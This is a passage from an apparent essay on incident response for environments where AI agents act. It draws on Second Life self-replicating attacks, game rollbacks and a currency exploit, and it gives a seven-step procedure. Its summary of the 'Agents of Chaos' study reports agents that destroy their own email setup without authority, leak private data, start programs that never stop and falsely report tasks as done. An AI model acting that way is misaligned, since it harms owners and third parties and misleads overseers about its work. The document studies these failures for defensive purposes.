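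But over the last weekend of April 2006, self-replicating objects forced Linden Lab to shut down the whole world twice. In Terdiman's *'Second Life' fending off denial-of-service attacks* (2006), a company vice president says the attacks cost customers money and disrupted weddings, and that the company was involving federal authorities. Freedom to Tinker had argued for calling the FBI after the earlier attacks, because the worst penalty an operator can impose is exile, which does not deter someone willing to leave.

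By that May, Linden Lab had a "grey goo fence", named after an imagined disaster in which tiny machines copy themselves until they cover the earth. The fence counted how often objects created or handed over other objects, and blocked further attempts above a limit. In Chung's forum discussion *Grey goo fence status?* (2006), Andrew Linden, the employee who wrote the fence, explains that it added "danger points" for riskier acts, such as a copy making more copies. Residents understood that an object and all its descendants shared one allowance. A shared allowance would also be a good rule for agents that can start other agents.

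The fence also blocked objects made by residents who meant no harm. In another discussion, Chung's *Grey Goo Fence* (2006), a teacher describes an object that handed out course materials to fewer than ten students. It had worked for months, but that September the fence blocked more than half of its deliveries. Andrew Linden traced the problem to a recent change, which he called "just a Bad Idea" and removed. Someone who grew artificial plants also had trouble, because the plants reproduced when they were healthy.

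*Grid Attacks and Approaches to Cope* (2006) reports three more attacks on September 18 and a count of about 160 of the objects on a single plot. During an October attack, the company posted updates on its progress, which Boing Boing (2006) reprinted. At 4:15 p.m. it announced that it had disabled all scripts and all payments to objects. Twenty minutes later it said it would restart every region in turn over the next few hours. Disabling the scripts first was sensible, because otherwise objects from neighbouring regions could have refilled each region as soon as it restarted. But it also stopped every legitimate script in the world. In Pinkerton's *another huge attack .. sigh* (2006), a resident called this "ridiculous" and asked for a way to switch off one person's scripts everywhere.

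On November 19, 2006, spinning golden rings filled Second Life. Linden Lab detected the attack and cleaned the servers within 15 minutes, according to The Register's *Second life plagued by 'grey goo' attack* (2006), but restoring nearly everything took about two hours. In the meantime, account balances were unreliable, clothes disappeared and teleportation did not work. A notice quoted in Garside's *Second Life splattered by Grey Goo* (2006) attributed the problems to the load on the database. *Worms in Second Life* (Mikko, 2006) reported that some residents still had no scripts a day later.

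The company had become much faster at responding, but the fence had not kept the rings out. The likely reason, according to *Second Life Goo and Dancing Pigs* (2006) on the blog A nearly impenetrable thicket of geekitude, is that the attackers were people who adapted to each new defence. The blog also notes that Second Life had always capped the number of objects in a region. Reaching the cap stopped the flood, but it also stopped everyone else from doing anything there, which was what the attackers wanted.

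### Undoing one account's acts

Once the spread has stopped, the operator needs to know what to put back. A log entry such as "agent 41 deleted paragraph 6" identifies the culprit, but the operator can't restore the paragraph unless the log also contains the old text. The log should also record what each agent read, so that an operator tracing an outbreak can find the agents that read a malicious message and check them next.

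Many Minecraft servers run add-on software that records every block a player places or removes. If a griefer tears down a house, a moderator can reverse that player's changes from the past day and leave everyone else's alone. This rollback is quick and hurts few bystanders, but it gets harder when other players have since repaired the damage or traded stolen items. The owner may have rebuilt a wall in a different stone, and the rollback could replace it with the old one. If the griefer stole ten diamonds from a chest and sold them, restoring the chest creates ten extra diamonds, while taking them from the buyer punishes someone who paid for them.

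A whole-world rollback avoids these conflicts by returning everything to the last saved copy. Suppose an attack begins at 2 p.m., the last copy dates from noon, and the operator is ready to restore it at 3 p.m. If 1,000 people were online throughout, they lose a total of 3,000 hours of play, even if the attack affected only 50 of them. More frequent copies reduce the loss, but the operator has to know when the attack began, because restoring a copy made after that point would bring the trouble back.

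Agents add a further complication because their memories may be stored outside the world that the operator restores. An agent that sold 50 tons of ore at 1 p.m. may have written down that it was paid. After the rollback, it has the ore again and no money, but its notes still record the sale. The operator should send every agent a list of what that agent did in the hours that were erased, or some will act on trades that have been undone.

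If the operator cannot restore a loss, it can compensate the victim, perhaps out of the offender's deposit. In a game about war, it may be fair to leave the victims to pay, as SpaceMolt did when the station that AetherWraith wrecked came back online within a day. In an environment for useful work, deployers might prefer to insure one another. If 200 deployers each have a 1% chance per month of losing 5,000 credits, a monthly premium of 50 credits from each covers the average loss. But this works only if the losses are spread out over time, and an outbreak that hits half the deployers at once would cost 500,000 credits, or 50 months of premiums. An insurance fund suits ordinary griefing much better than outbreaks, for which it would need large reserves or an outside insurer.

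### Ten billion in new money

The developers of Prosperous Universe, an online game about running a space company, had to settle for a partial repair in May 2026. In the developer's log *Under Attack*, Michi describes investigating more than ten alternate accounts when he noticed an impossible amount of fuel in one ship. He deleted the accounts, found a flaw that let players create almost unlimited fuel, and fixed it.

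Soon after Michi left the office, a company only a few minutes old began trading enormous amounts of fuel. He deleted that company too, and another on Tuesday. Early the next morning, before he was at work, the attacker sold more fuel and used the money to buy other goods on the exchanges. There was evidently a second flaw. Michi deleted the account, watched for suspicious new companies, and searched the database's record of events until he could reproduce the attack. He then fixed the flaw, and had seen no similar attack by the time he wrote about it.

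The game's automated fuel trader can create money to pay for what it buys, and it created roughly 10 billion units of currency during the attacks. Deleting the attacker's accounts destroyed the money still in them, so the money supply rose visibly but less than the developers had feared. The deletions could not recover money the attacker had already spent. Honest sellers presumably kept that money, while goods the attacker still held vanished with the accounts. Taking the money back would have punished people who had only accepted a good offer.

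Michi deleted accounts three times before he understood the second attack. He could still work it out because the record of events survived the deletions. If the system had erased each account's history along with the account, he would have destroyed his best evidence.

### When the damage is somewhere else

Michi could delete the fuel, the money and the companies because they existed only in his database. But AI agents often act on systems that belong to other people.

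*Agents of Chaos* shows what this can lead to. Shapira and co-authors gave six agents their own virtual computers, on which they could run any command, with permanent storage, email accounts and access to Discord. The paper describes eleven cases from two weeks of testing, including leaks of private information, destructive commands, runaway use of computing, impersonation, and unsafe habits passing from one agent to another. In some cases, an agent reported finishing a task when it had not.

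In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret, and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after the researcher approved the idea twice, Ash wiped its whole email set-up and announced that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the email system by hand, and found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Ash then published a post about the episode on Moltbook, and another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Reinstalling the email system repaired the machine but did not undo the post or the accusation.

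The leaks were worse because nothing could reverse them. An operator could restore every file on an agent's computer to the previous day's version, but that would not retrieve an email already sent to a stranger. Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number but handed over the entire email that contained it, along with bank details and medical information. The researchers had invented Jarvis's owner and planted the information.

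The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not try to measure how often they occur. They also ignored the security advice for OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on, by giving untrusted people access to the agents. So the cases are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they don't show how likely it is in a careful set-up.

The table compares what an operator can repair in different situations.

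| What the agent did | Possible repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted text in the shared folder | Restore it from the log | Decisions others made without it |
| Paid another account in the environment | Reverse the payment | Whatever the recipient bought |
| Paid someone outside it | Ask for a refund | The whole loss |
| Deleted files on another firm's system | Ask the firm to use its backup | All work since the backup |
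| Revealed a password | Have the owner change it | Anything someone did with it first |
| Revealed medical details | Ask the recipient to delete them | The recipient's knowledge |

Most of the damage in Second Life was to things that Linden Lab could delete or restore, although the spoiled weddings show that even games were never completely sealed off. An operator of agents has to rely more on preventing or delaying actions that have effects outside its environment. If the operator usually takes 15 minutes to notice an outbreak, it could hold emails to new recipients for 20 minutes and cancel them if something goes wrong. This would annoy honest deployers, because it would add more than three hours to an exchange in which an agent sends ten emails and waits for a reply to each. The operator should therefore lift the delay once a recipient has replied.

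### An incident procedure

The order below assumes that whatever the operator switches off in the first step stays off until the last.

1. Pause the function that spreads the harm, such as posting or starting new agents, and leave the rest running if possible. Any moderator should be able to do this alone, and software should do it automatically when activity passes a set limit, since attacks also come at night. The danger is panic. While working on World of Warcraft, Jeff Kaplan got a call at two in the morning from an employee who was killing every player in a region because of an exploit, as he told GamesRadar+. In *Agents of Chaos*, an owner took down an agent that seemed stuck in an endless conversation, but a person had been prompting it all along. A pause should therefore delete nothing, and should end after an hour unless someone senior extends it.

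2. Isolate the affected accounts, along with their outgoing messages, payments and passwords. The engineer on duty should decide how far to go. It is easy to miss a carrier, such as a memory file or a program that an agent left running. When someone asked Ash to keep an eye on a file, it started two background programs that had no stopping point, and ending the conversation would not have ended them.

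3. Preserve the logs and a copy of the current state, including the agents' memory files. This should happen automatically with every pause, and nobody working on the clean-up should be able to delete the copy. The usual mistake is to start deleting first. Another is to rely on an agent's own summary, since Ash's would have said that the secret was gone.

4. Restore what was lost, starting on a private copy of the environment. The engineer can reverse one account's acts, but a whole-world rollback should need the approval of someone who answers to the bystanders. If the restored version still contains the malicious message, the outbreak will start again.

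5. Notify everyone affected. Whoever leads the response should have posted a brief notice during the pause, and should now explain what happened and what the operator could not restore. People outside the environment whose information leaked should hear first, as soon as the operator knows, because they may need to change a password. Operators may be tempted to stay silent, but DseWiki's host never heard from OpenAI, and its moderator went on deleting pages for weeks after the agents had stopped. A notice can also do harm if it explains the exploit before the operator has fixed it.

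6. Patch the flaw. One engineer should write the repair and another should approve it after replaying the attack from the logs on a test copy. They should replay a day of honest activity too, which would probably have revealed that Linden Lab's first limit broke residents' products. Michi's first repair worked, but the attacker had a second flaw, so the engineers should also look for other ways to get the same result.

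7. Reopen in stages, with reading first, then slow posting, and normal speed last. Someone who did not write the patch should decide when to move on, because its author will be keen to see it work. In World of Warcraft, the plague died down whenever a city emptied and flared up again when players came back, so a quiet hour with nobody there is poor evidence that an outbreak is over. The operator should let a small group of agents in and check them, and the bots that serve them, before admitting the rest.
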